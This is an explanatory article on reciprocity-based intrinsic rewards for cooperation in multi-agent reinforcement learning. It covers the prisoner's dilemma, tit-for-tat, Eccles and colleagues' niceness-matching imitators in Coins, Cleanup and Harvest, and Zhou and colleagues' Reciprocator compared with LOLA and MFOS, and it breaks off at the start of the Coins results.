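# Reciprocity-based reward signals for cooperative behaviour in AI systems

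## Reciprocity, social dilemmas and reward

Reciprocity is the practice of answering help with help, and harm with harm or with the withdrawal of help. Biologists and social scientists use it to explain why unrelated, self-interested individuals cooperate. AI researchers have tried to build it into machines, mainly through the reward signal, a number that a learning program (an agent) receives during training and adjusts its behaviour to increase. A reciprocity-based signal rewards the agent according to how it treats others in light of how they have treated it. The designer hopes that cooperation will become the agent's best policy and that others will no longer benefit from exploiting it, which means gaining at its expense while it continues to cooperate. It remains unclear whether such cooperation lasts when agents keep learning, when a partner tries to exploit them, or when the partner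 or the game changes.

Animals show reciprocity in a simple form. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) describes an experiment by Krams and colleagues with pied flycatchers, small birds that drive owls away from their nests. One neighbouring pair had helped a nesting pair against an owl, and another had stayed away. An hour later, an owl appeared at each neighbour's nest. Of 32 nesting pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the neighbours that had helped, 2 stayed at home, and none defended the neighbours that had not helped.

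Under direct reciprocity, I respond to how you treated me. Under indirect reciprocity, I respond to how you treated others, which I know from your reputation. Both require me to recognise you and remember something about your conduct, and indirect reciprocity also requires a way for news about you to reach me. Stevens and Duque add a generalised form, in which someone who has just received help passes it on to the next person they meet. This form needs no memory of individuals, so it cannot single out an exploiter.

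### The prisoner's dilemma

Reciprocity matters most in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
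|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3 for me, 3 for my partner | 0 for me, 5 for my partner |
| I defect | 5 for me, 0 for my partner | 1 for me, 1 for my partner |

Defecting earns me 5 points instead of 3 if my partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if my partner defects. So defecting is better for me whatever my partner does. The same is true for my partner, so we both defect and get 1 point each, when we could have had 3 each by cooperating.

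Other payoffs can also create a dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the general conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or an even chance of exploiting the other player and being exploited. There must also be a motive to defect, either greed (defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with them) or fear (mutual defection is better than cooperating alone). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Du and colleagues also point out that, outside the payoff table, cooperating is rarely a single move. An agent has to learn a whole course of action that amounts to cooperating, its effects may be delayed, and it can cooperate to different degrees.

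### When tit-for-tat holds

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, provided neither player knows which round is the last. If both know, each does best to defect in that round, because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fourteen entries and a random rule played each other. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries, whose designers knew the first result.

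Tit-for-tat gives its partner a reason to cooperate only if future rounds count enough. Let *w* be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because players value later payoffs less and may never meet again. One point in every round is then worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*).

Tit-for-tat is always about to either cooperate or defect. The best reply to it needs only one fixed move for each case, which leaves three courses of play to compare.

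| Play against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 2/3 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − *w*) | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − *w*²) | 6.7 | 9 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round. This total equals the cooperator's when *w* = 1/2, so constant defection gains nothing at or above that value. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and breaks even with the cooperator at *w* = 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, tit-for-tat therefore deters constant defection but not alternation.

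Even at a high *w*, this stability is limited. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players also earns 3 points every round, so the payoffs don't stop unconditional cooperators from multiplying, and a later defector can easily exploit them. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that theorists have made conflicting claims about whether strategies like tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable. Errors also disrupt cooperation, since one mistaken defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to retaliate in turn.

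From the tournaments Axelrod drew four properties of successful strategies, which later designers of learning agents have borrowed under short names:

- Nice: never be the first to defect.
- Clear: behave in a way that the partner can recognise and adapt to.
- Provocable: respond to a defection nobody provoked.
- Forgiving: return to cooperation after responding.

In his short adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod recalls that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, and was surprised that the tournaments favoured a quick response to defection. If a defection goes unanswered, he explains, the other player learns that defecting is rewarded. He also observes that tit-for-tat never outscores the partner it is playing. Its high totals come from getting others to cooperate.

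### How an agent learns from reward

Entrants to Axelrod's tournaments wrote their strategies by hand, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns one by trial and error. Its policy, or rule for acting, gives the probability of each available action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, and it changes its policy to increase the sum of future rewards. A discount factor, which plays the role of *w*, gives later rewards less weight in that sum.

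The Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given situation. The advantage is how much higher that action's Q-value is than the average for the agent's actions in the same situation. Many algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

For an agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner, the Q-value of cooperating is 30 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent defects once and then returns to cooperating, it gets 5, then 0, then 3 per round from the third round on, for a discounted total of 29.3. Defection therefore has an advantage of −0.7. This is a small margin for a learner that has to estimate these values from noisy experience, especially because defecting gains 2 points immediately. If the partner always defects, cooperation has the negative advantage instead, which is −1 for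 a single act of cooperation by an agent that otherwise always defects.

When a task's own reward leads to unwanted behaviour, a designer can add an intrinsic reward, a second term that does not come from the task. Most reciprocity signals are intrinsic rewards. With language models, a designer can also use preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labelled.

### Why selfish learners end in defection

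A selfish learner, often called a naive learner, trains only on its own task reward and treats other agents as part of the environment. Suppose two of them start out playing at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. The partner's next move does not depend on the learner's current one, so cooperating brings no later gain to make up the difference. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and after that, cooperating with the other still earns less than defecting.

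Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show exactly when cooperation benefits a player in a game where cooperating costs the giver *c* and brings the partner a larger benefit *b*. They describe each player by two probabilities, that of cooperating after the partner cooperated and that of cooperating after the partner defected. The player's reciprocity index (they say "degree of reciprocity") is the first minus the second. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for anyone who acts the same whatever the partner does, including someone who plays at random. If I raise my long-run rate of cooperation by some amount, my partner's rate rises by that amount times my partner's index. Each extra unit of cooperation costs me *c* and brings back *b* times the index, so it raises my payoff only if the index exceeds *c*/*b*. When the benefit is twice the cost,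 my partner must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after I cooperate than after I defect for me to break even.

In principle, a small group of reciprocators can outscore the defectors around it. With Axelrod's payoffs and *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat scores 30 against its own kind and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors score 10 among themselves. The tit-for-tat players therefore do better than the defectors once more than one in 21 of their interactions is with each other. Two selfish learners with no history do not start with such a group.

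McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of selfish learners starting from 100,000 random pairs of strategies, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. About 6% of the runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority in mutual defection. The learners could have reciprocated, since each could base its move on the previous round. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), the agents could also have used tit-for-tat or other strategies that sustain cooperation. But cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the better move whatever the partner did, at which point the game was no longer a dilemma. The paper's explanation is that constant defection often has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it.

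Agents that weigh the future heavily do not always cooperate more, although Axelrod's calculation might suggest they would. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), where agents could gather apples and fire a beam at a rival, those with a higher discount factor defected more readily. Patience supports cooperation when the partner already reciprocates. Otherwise, it may make an agent better at using aggression to gain later rewards.

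Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception, in which selfish learners come to cooperate because they learn at different speeds. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each improving its strategy against the whole population at once. When all learned at the same speed, they ended in unconditional defection. When the speeds varied widely around the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, at the costs they used, forgives just under half of defections. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving. When speeds varied, however, slow learners kept returning cooperation at a high rate until the whole population had stopped forgiving, which was enough to make cooperation beneficial. The result shows that selfish learning does not always lead to defection. However, these agents had two-number strategies and could compute exactly which change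 would help them, so they differ greatly from a neural network learning from samples.

### Paying everyone the group's total

The obvious remedy is to give every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sums are 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect. Each agent then gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

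One problem with a shared reward is that it does not depend on which agent earned it. An agent that does nothing receives the same reward as the teammate doing the work, so it may learn to do nothing. Du and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem.

The other drawback is exploitation, which Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) give as a reason to prefer reciprocity in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. When an agent trained on the total reward plays with a selfish newcomer who always defects, the total is 5 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it cooperates. The newcomer takes all 5 points every round, and the training gives the agent no reason to stop cooperating. Eccles and colleagues also object that agents in the real world often cannot observe one another's rewards.

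McAvoy and colleagues tested a learner that pursues the group's total payoff while the two players' payoffs are close, and shifts towards closing the gap when one player does better than the other. Paired with a selfish learner, it brought most runs to mutual cooperation, even when both began by always defecting, a state from which two selfish learners never escaped. This works because the learner comes to cooperate conditionally, so the selfish partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating. But in games where both players must change course together to gain anything, even two such learners could get stuck at a poor outcome. And when players could switch learning rules about as fast as they adjusted their strategies, selection favoured selfish learning. The fairer rule became more common only when learning rules changed more slowly.

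### What a reciprocity signal has to contain

The group's total reward reflects how my act affects you, but not how you have behaved towards me. A reciprocity signal must reflect both, so it has three parts: an estimate of how my act affects you, a record of how your acts affected me, and a rule that combines them so that helping you earns me more after you have helped me than after you have harmed me.

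Each of these parts is simple in tit-for-tat. The payoff table fixes the effect of my act, since my cooperation is worth 3 points to you if you cooperate and 4 if you defect. The record is your last move, and the rule is to copy it. In a richer environment, each part is harder to specify. Eccles and colleagues estimate how behaviour affects others with either a formula written for the particular game or a neural network. Their rule penalises an agent for any gap between how it treats its partner and how its partner treats it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, use a much simpler record, the agent's own past rewards. The agent then doesn't have to observe its partner's actions, but its rewards can also fall through bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that an agent needs to understand the intentions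 behind an action as well as its consequences.

### Four tests of stable cooperation

Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted agents that cooperate with pure cooperators, avoid exploitation by pure defectors and give everyone else a reason to cooperate. That is a good standard for a finished agent, but it doesn't cover whether the agent could have learned this behaviour alongside other learners, or whether the behaviour would last. Cooperation is stable in this fuller sense if it passes four tests.

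1. It arises while the agents learn together. Learning to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat program is a much easier task, because the program reciprocates from the first move and never drifts.

2. It withstands an exploiter. A constant defector is the minimum, and a poor substitute for a partner who searches for weaknesses. At *w* = 0.6 tit-for-tat holds a constant defector to 6.5 points, below the 7.5 that steady cooperation would bring, and yields 7.8 to an alternator.

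3. It lasts under further training. In the experiments of Eccles and colleagues, selfish agents behaved well while they trained alongside reciprocating ones. When training continued without the reciprocators, the selfish agents went back to free-riding. Their good behaviour had been a response to the company they kept.

4. It carries over to new partners and games. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with strangers as a challenge in its own right: an agent must reciprocate with willing partners, resist the others, and cope with conventions it never met in training. An agent that has only ever played against copies of itself has had no practice at telling these partners apart.

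## Rewarding an agent for matching its partner's behaviour

When agents walk around a map, a single step is neither cooperation nor defection, so tit-for-tat can't work by copying a partner's last move. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind instead scored how well each agent had recently treated others, and rewarded one agent for keeping its score close to another's.

The experiments use two kinds of agent, an innovator that learns selfishly and an imitator that also receives an intrinsic reward for matching the innovator. Both learn at the same time with the same algorithm, and neither has a policy prepared in advance. If the imitator responds quickly enough, the innovator should learn that others treat it as it treats them, and treat them better out of self-interest.

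### The matching reward

Eccles and colleagues call the score niceness. With *N* for niceness, the imitator receives this intrinsic reward at each step:

intrinsic reward = −(*N* of the imitator − *N* of the innovator)²

The imitator loses reward when its score differs from the innovator's, and a difference of a given size reduces the reward equally whether the imitator treats others better or worse than the innovator does. Without the penalty for treating others better, the imitator would have no added reason to withdraw its help from an innovator that stops helping.

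Two agents that harm each other equally also have equal scores, so the matching reward does not favour cooperation by itself. The incentive to cooperate comes from the innovator, which earns more from the game when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Eccles and colleagues therefore want imitators that do not start out antisocial, because an innovator that meets only harm early in training may never learn that others would return its help.

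Niceness is a sum over an agent's past acts in which older acts count for less:

*N* = *n*(now) + *γ* *n*(one step ago) + *γ*² *n*(two steps ago) + …

Here *n* is the niceness of a single act, and *γ* is 0.95 in all the experiments. *γ* reduces the weight of past acts, so it determines how fast the imitator forgives, whereas the discount factor in the previous section reduced the weight of future rewards. An act from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as a present one, and an act from 50 steps ago counts 8% as much.

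Another constant sets the size of the penalty relative to the game's reward. Eccles and colleagues tuned it separately for each game and each way of scoring niceness, and their values range from 0.02 to 3. A designer who applies the method to a new game will probably need to tune it again.

### Two ways to score niceness

The simpler way is a hand-written count, which is easiest to follow in Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. Two players, each assigned a colour, move on a five-by-five grid where coins in both colours appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore benefits the taker but leaves the pair 1 point worse off.

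*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) relates the game to the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that the players pick up a coin at every step. Two players who take only coins of their own colour then average 0.5 points each per step, while two who take coins of either colour average 0. If only one player defects by taking both colours, it averages more than 0.5 and the other averages less than 0.

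For Coins, Eccles and colleagues gave an act a niceness of −1 if it takes a wrong coin and 0 otherwise. Suppose the innovator has taken one wrong coin and the imitator none, and the imitator can now take a coin in the innovator's colour. The formula gives these squared gaps, before weighting:

| Innovator took a wrong coin | Squared gap if the imitator leaves the coin | Squared gap if the imitator takes it |
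|---|---|---|
| Just now | 1 | 0 |
| 5 steps ago | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 14 steps ago | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 30 steps ago | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

For 13 steps after the innovator's offence, taking the coin reduces the imitator's penalty. From the 14th step on, taking it increases the penalty, so the intrinsic reward no longer supports retaliation. Taking the coin always earns the imitator a point, so the penalty must be large enough to deter it from doing so when the innovator has behaved well.

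A hand-written count depends on a designer who already knows which acts do harm. The alternative is a niceness network, which learns this from the imitator's experience. It makes two estimates of the imitator's future return. One, *V*, uses only the innovator's present situation, and the other, *Q*, also uses the act that the innovator chooses there. The niceness of the act is the difference:

*n* = *Q*(situation, act) − *V*(situation)

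This has the same form as the advantage in the previous section, but it uses the innovator's act and the imitator's return. A negative value means the act lowered the imitator's expected return below its average for that situation. The imitator has to observe the innovator's situation and actions, but it does not need to know the innovator's rewards.

The imitator scores its own acts with the same network. These scores can be wrong for acts that the innovator rarely takes, because the network has few examples of them to learn from. An innovator that always defects, for instance, supplies no examples of cooperation. Eccles and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, for acts that the innovator would be very unlikely to take in the same situation.

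### Results in Coins

With either kind of imitator, the pair earned more in total than two selfish agents and left more of the coins to their owners. Neither kind produced near-perfect cooperation.

Eccles and colleagues also checked whether the network had learned to separate harmful acts from harmless ones. Over 100 episodes played with the final policies, the network gave the innovator's acts an average niceness of −0.35 when the innovator took a wrong coin, −0.004 when it took its own coin, and 0.007 when it took no coin. The network had therefore learned the distinction without a designer's help.

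The score of −0.35 is much smaller in magnitude than the 2 points a player loses when its partner takes a wrong coin. One likely reason is that a player beside a wrong coin will often take it, so *V* already includes much of the expected loss. The network also gave low scores to steps that brought the innovator closer to a wrong coin, which attributes the loss to several actions.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

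In Coins, the harm is immediate and only one player could have caused it. Cleanup and Harvest have five players, each of whom sees only part of the map, and the effects of selfishness come later. Eccles and colleagues used the versions from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Both games are still in use, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test games, includes them along with Coins.

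In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, slowing apple growth and eventually stopping it. Each episode starts with just enough waste to stop growth, so someone has to clean the river before anyone can earn points. Cleaning brings no reward, so a player does better by collecting apples while others clean.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. According to Hughes and colleagues, the chance that an apple appears on an empty spot at a given step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. Fast harvesting benefits the individual player, but if the players strip a patch bare, it never recovers.

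Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some from picking apples in sparse areas. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed.

Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with four imitators. In Cleanup, the hand-written score counted how often an agent removed waste. Groups with imitators cleaned and earned far more than groups of selfish agents. The niceness network eventually performed nearly as well as the hand-written score, although it had to learn during play that cleaning helps others. In one typical episode, the innovator periodically went to the river to clean, and several imitators joined it.

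In Harvest, the hand-written score for taking an apple was the number of other apples within two squares, up to three. This closely follows the game's regrowth rule, so the designers gave these imitators much of the solution. Selfish agents did well early in training, then worse as they became more efficient at stripping the map. By the end of training, they collected apples, on average, a tenth of the way through an episode, compared with halfway for perfectly even harvesting.

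Groups with imitators went through the same decline and then recovered. Groups using the hand-written score recovered sooner and reached a higher return than groups using the network. Even after training, the network groups came fairly close to exhausting the apples. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help the network learn, because one agent's harvesting affects the others more when few apples are left.

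Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) add in *The Imitation Game*, a short conference version of the work, that every agent in the groups with imitators was better off than the selfish agents. The imitators therefore did not sacrifice their own returns to produce the improvement.

### What the cooperation depends on

Imitators receive one penalty for a gap in niceness and another for unlikely acts, so the second alone might have produced the cooperation. Eccles and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by removing each penalty in turn. With only the penalty for unlikely acts, the group did no better than selfish agents. Results varied more between training runs when only the niceness penalty was used.

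Copying the innovator's policy fails because it does not make the imitator respond to what the innovator has just done. An imitator may learn over many episodes that the innovator cleans about a tenth of the time, and do the same. If the innovator then stops cleaning halfway through an episode, the imitator keeps cleaning at the same rate. Its reciprocity index is 0, and the innovator has no reason to change.

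Eccles and colleagues also measured how strongly agents responded to one another in Cleanup. They trained a separate network to predict the agents' actions and used the strength of its internal connections between agents as a measure of influence. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 when the imitators used the hand-written score. It was 0.35 when they used the learned score from the niceness network, only a little higher than the 0.27 between selfish agents.

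Agents also returned to free-riding in Cleanup, as described in the previous section, when they continued training without imitators. These agents were several copies of one innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators. It had learned that cleaning brings more reward when others imitate it, but the copies did not imitate one another. This kind of cooperation lasts only while the group has enough reciprocators.

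It is unclear how many imitators are needed to make selfish agents cooperate, because the main experiments always have a single innovator. When the innovator cleans, up to four imitators clean as well, so it gets a large return on its effort. If there were several selfish agents, each would have less influence on the imitators and a weaker reason to cooperate. Each imitator also compares itself only with the innovator. Eccles and colleagues suggest training several imitators that adjust to everyone, but leave this for later work.

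The innovator also provides a modest test of whether the imitators can be exploited. It learned to stop free-riding, which it would have continued if that had earned it more. But it learned by trial and error while the imitators were still learning, so it never had the chance to search a fully trained imitator for weaknesses.

### Clear responses and complex games

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat ("Markov" refers to games that move from one state to the next) does better in Coins. Eccles and colleagues say it solves the dilemma perfectly, but they give no numerical comparison because they rebuilt the game for their own experiments.

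Approximate Markov tit-for-tat does most of its learning before it plays with its partner. It trains a cooperative policy to maximise the players' total reward and a defecting policy to maximise its own. During play, it simulates how the game would continue under the cooperative policy and uses the result to classify the partner's latest action as cooperative or not. It then follows a fixed rule to choose between the two policies.

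Eccles and colleagues attribute the difference to clarity, one of the properties that Axelrod drew from his tournaments. An agent that switches from full cooperation to full defection gives a learning partner an obvious consequence, while the imitator's response is weaker. In Coins, at most about 50 coins appear in an episode of 500 steps, so a new coin in the innovator's colour appears only about once every 20 steps. The imitator's penalty favours retaliation for 13 steps, so an innovator that takes a wrong coin may see no response before the imitator has forgiven it.

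The clearer method is harder to use in complex games. It needs a model of the game accurate enough to simulate and access to the other agents' rewards during training. It also assumes that there is one cooperative policy to learn. In Cleanup, the total reward is highest when some agents clean and others collect apples, regardless of who does which. An agent trained to expect one division of labour could mistake another for defection. Two fixed policies also cannot match a partner that cooperates only partly. The matching reward avoids these problems, but it produces a less distinct response.

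Eccles and colleagues proposed combining a learned judgement of others' behaviour with a sharp switch between policies. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built a two-player agent along these lines. During play, it learns one cooperative policy and one harmful one, using only its own reward. While cooperating, it adds up how much less it gains from its partner's actions than it would from a cooperative partner's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

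Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 points and mutual defection a total of 2. Two selfish learners ended with a total of 2. When they disabled the switch, so that their agent always followed its cooperative policy, the agent earned 0.7 points and the selfish learner earned 3.7. With the switch, the total reached 5.99, even though both agents were still learning.

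The switch was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup. Two selfish learners reached a total of 14. Replacing one with the switching agent raised the total to 16, and replacing one with the agent that always cooperated raised it to 18. These are averages over five runs with wide variation, so the order is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that the switching agent often punished its partner by firing a beam that put the partner out of action for five rounds, during which the partner could not clean the river.

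### Why the learned score needs symmetry

The niceness network learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator. The imitator also uses it to score its own actions, and those scores are correct only if the same action would affect the innovator in the same way. Eccles and colleagues therefore require both agents to have the same possible situations and actions, the same observations in the same situation, and the same payoffs. Even Coins needed an adjustment, because taking a red coin is harmless when one player does it and harmful when the other does. They swapped the colours in what the innovator sees, so that each agent's own coins look alike to the network.

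Swapping colours would not correct for a difference in payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a version of Coins in which one player earns more than the other. The high earner loses 3 points when the low earner takes its coin, but the low earner loses only 1 when the high earner takes its coin. If the low earner were an imitator, its network would learn from its own losses that taking a wrong coin does 1 point of harm. It would then take one coin for each coin it lost, doing three times the harm it had suffered. The hand-written count has the same fault because it scores every wrong coin as −1.

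Morri and colleagues' agent also estimates its partner's position by imagining the roles reversed, but they say the two players need only the same actions and the same order of preference among outcomes. The agent still reached full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where one player received 3 for mutual cooperation and the other 7. In that game, though, mutual cooperation is clearly the fair exchange from either player's position.

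In other unequal games, the players may disagree about what a fair exchange is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) identifies this as an obstacle that is absent from simple social dilemmas. In the unequal version of Coins, the low earner could respond to the theft of a coin by stealing one back or by inflicting an equal loss of points, and a reward for matching does not specify which response counts as a match. Eccles and colleagues suggest that indirect reciprocity may support cooperation better than versions of tit-for-tat when the players' positions differ.

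## Rewarding an agent for repaying help and harm

The imitator in the previous section judges its acts by how much the same acts would harm it, so it misjudges them when its partner would lose more or less than it would. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces the Reciprocator, an agent that separately estimates how much its partner's acts change its own expected return and how much its acts change its partner's. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of the two and earns an intrinsic reward for answering help with help and harm with harm.

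This removes the need for symmetrical players, but the agent must now know its partner's rewards, which the niceness network of Eccles and colleagues did not need. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards.

### Value influence and the balance

The value influence of my act is the partner's expected return given that act, minus what the partner could expect on average over my possible acts:

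value influence = *Q* of the partner(situation, both acts) − average of *Q* of the partner over my possible acts

The average weights each of my possible acts by how likely I am to take it and holds the partner's act fixed. The formula has the same form as the advantage, but uses my act and the partner's return.

Zhou and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. My partner therefore gets 2 more points if I cooperate than if I defect, whatever the partner does. If I cooperate half the time, then counting only the present round, cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting −1.

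The Reciprocator updates its balance *B* at every step:

*B*(now) = *B*(before) + partner's influence on me − my influence on the partner

A positive balance means the agent owes its partner help. Zhou and colleagues adapted this balance from approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which keeps a similar running total of a partner's gains from defecting. They subtract the agent's own influence on its partner so that the agent can bring the balance back to zero by repaying help or harm. Otherwise, a single helpful or harmful act could justify rewarding or punishing the partner indefinitely.

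The intrinsic reward, which they call the reciprocal reward, is a product:

reciprocal reward = *B*(before) × my influence on the partner

The reward is positive when the two factors have the same sign. To keep the arithmetic simple, the players take turns in the example below, although they act at the same time in the experiments.

| Event | Reciprocal reward | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
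| Start | | 0 |
| The partner helps me by 2 | | 2 |
| I help the partner by 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0.5 |
| The partner harms me by 2 | | −1.5 |
| I harm the partner by 1 | −1.5 × −1 = 1.5 | −0.5 |

The agent multiplies this reward by a fixed weight and adds it to the task reward. Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by hand, 5 for the prisoner's dilemma and 1 for Coins.

### Reward for revenge

In the last row, I earn 1.5 by doing harm. A Reciprocator earns a positive reward for repaying harm, just as it does for repaying help, whereas an imitator that retaliates under the matching reward of Eccles and colleagues can at best reduce a penalty to zero.

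The agent also earns more for taking too much revenge. With a balance of −1.5, harming the partner by 1 earns 1.5, while harming it by 3 earns 4.5, even though 3 is twice the outstanding amount. The agent gains reward by helping and loses it by doing further harm only after the excessive harm has moved the balance to +1.5.

In the unequal version of Coins described in the previous section, for example, a theft costs the high earner 3 points and the low earner 1. The balance counts points rather than coins, so, ignoring the averages that the formula subtracts, a high earner that lost one coin would have to take three to restore the balance. A low earner that lost one coin could retaliate only by doing three times the damage it had suffered, and it would receive the full reward for doing so.

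The formula also encourages an agent to make amends, but it could encourage the agent to do harm in order to repair it. If an agent harms its partner by 1 when its balance is zero, it receives no reciprocal reward or penalty, but its balance rises to 1. It can then earn a reward of 1 by helping the partner by 1. The subtracted average limits this problem, because an act that the agent nearly always takes in a given situation has almost no influence by this measure.

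### Shaping what the partner learns

Retaliation usually reduces an agent's reward immediately, while the benefit arrives only after the partner has changed its policy, perhaps many episodes later. A selfish learner adjusts its behaviour to the return within an episode, so the later benefit doesn't reinforce its retaliation. The reciprocal reward gives the agent an immediate incentive to retaliate and to return help.

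When the partner harms a Reciprocator, the balance becomes negative and the Reciprocator earns reward by harming the partner back. This lowers the partner's return in the steps after its harmful act, so when the partner next learns, it estimates a lower Q-value for that act and takes it less often. Returned help raises the Q-value of helpful acts in the same way. The partner can be an ordinary selfish learner, and the Reciprocator doesn't need to know how it learns.

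This is a form of opponent shaping, which means choosing actions to influence what another agent learns to do. Zhou and colleagues compare the Reciprocator with two earlier methods that shape opponents more directly.

The first is LOLA, named after *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). It looks one learning step further ahead than a selfish learner does:

- Selfish learner: increase my return, given my policy and your policy.
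- LOLA: increase my return, given my policy and your policy after your next learning step.

LOLA takes into account that your next learning step depends on my policy. Suppose I become more likely to answer defection with defection. That may do little to improve my return against your current policy, but it makes defection less profitable for you, so your next step is towards cooperation, which benefits me. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

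LOLA has to predict its partner's learning step, using either the partner's actual policy parameters or a model fitted to the partner's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers have shown LOLA and its successors to work only with partners that use plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Modern agents often adjust the rate for each parameter and learn from stored experience, which makes their next step much harder to predict.

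The second method, MFOS (model-free opponent shaping), learns from experience how partners change. It treats an entire episode, and the learning that follows, as one move in a longer game. An outer policy decides how the agent will play each episode, and training improves that policy based on the return over a series of episodes, 16 in these experiments. MFOS needs no formula for the partner's learning, but it does need many training runs against partners that the designer can repeatedly reset to their starting policies, which is rarely possible with a partner whose interests differ.

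### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Zhou and colleagues paired the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, calculating the expected payoffs exactly. These are the average rewards from some of the pairings:

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | Selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Selfish learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
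| MFOS | Selfish learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | Selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator | MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of −1, and mutual defection gives −2. Two selfish learners defect almost all the time, but replacing one of them with a Reciprocator brings both players close to full cooperation. MFOS gets a higher reward against a selfish learner than the Reciprocator does, but it leaves that learner little better off than under mutual defection. Shaping can therefore be used for exploitation as well as cooperation.

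MFOS also gained slightly at the Reciprocator's expense, by 0.08 points. The Reciprocator did much better against MFOS than the selfish learner did, and MFOS is a more demanding opponent than a constant defector because it searches for ways to influence its partner. But these agents used simple strategies that depended only on the previous round, so an exploiter had few weaknesses to look for.

### Results in Coins

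In Coins, Zhou and colleagues used the same rewards as in the previous section, with episodes of 32 steps.

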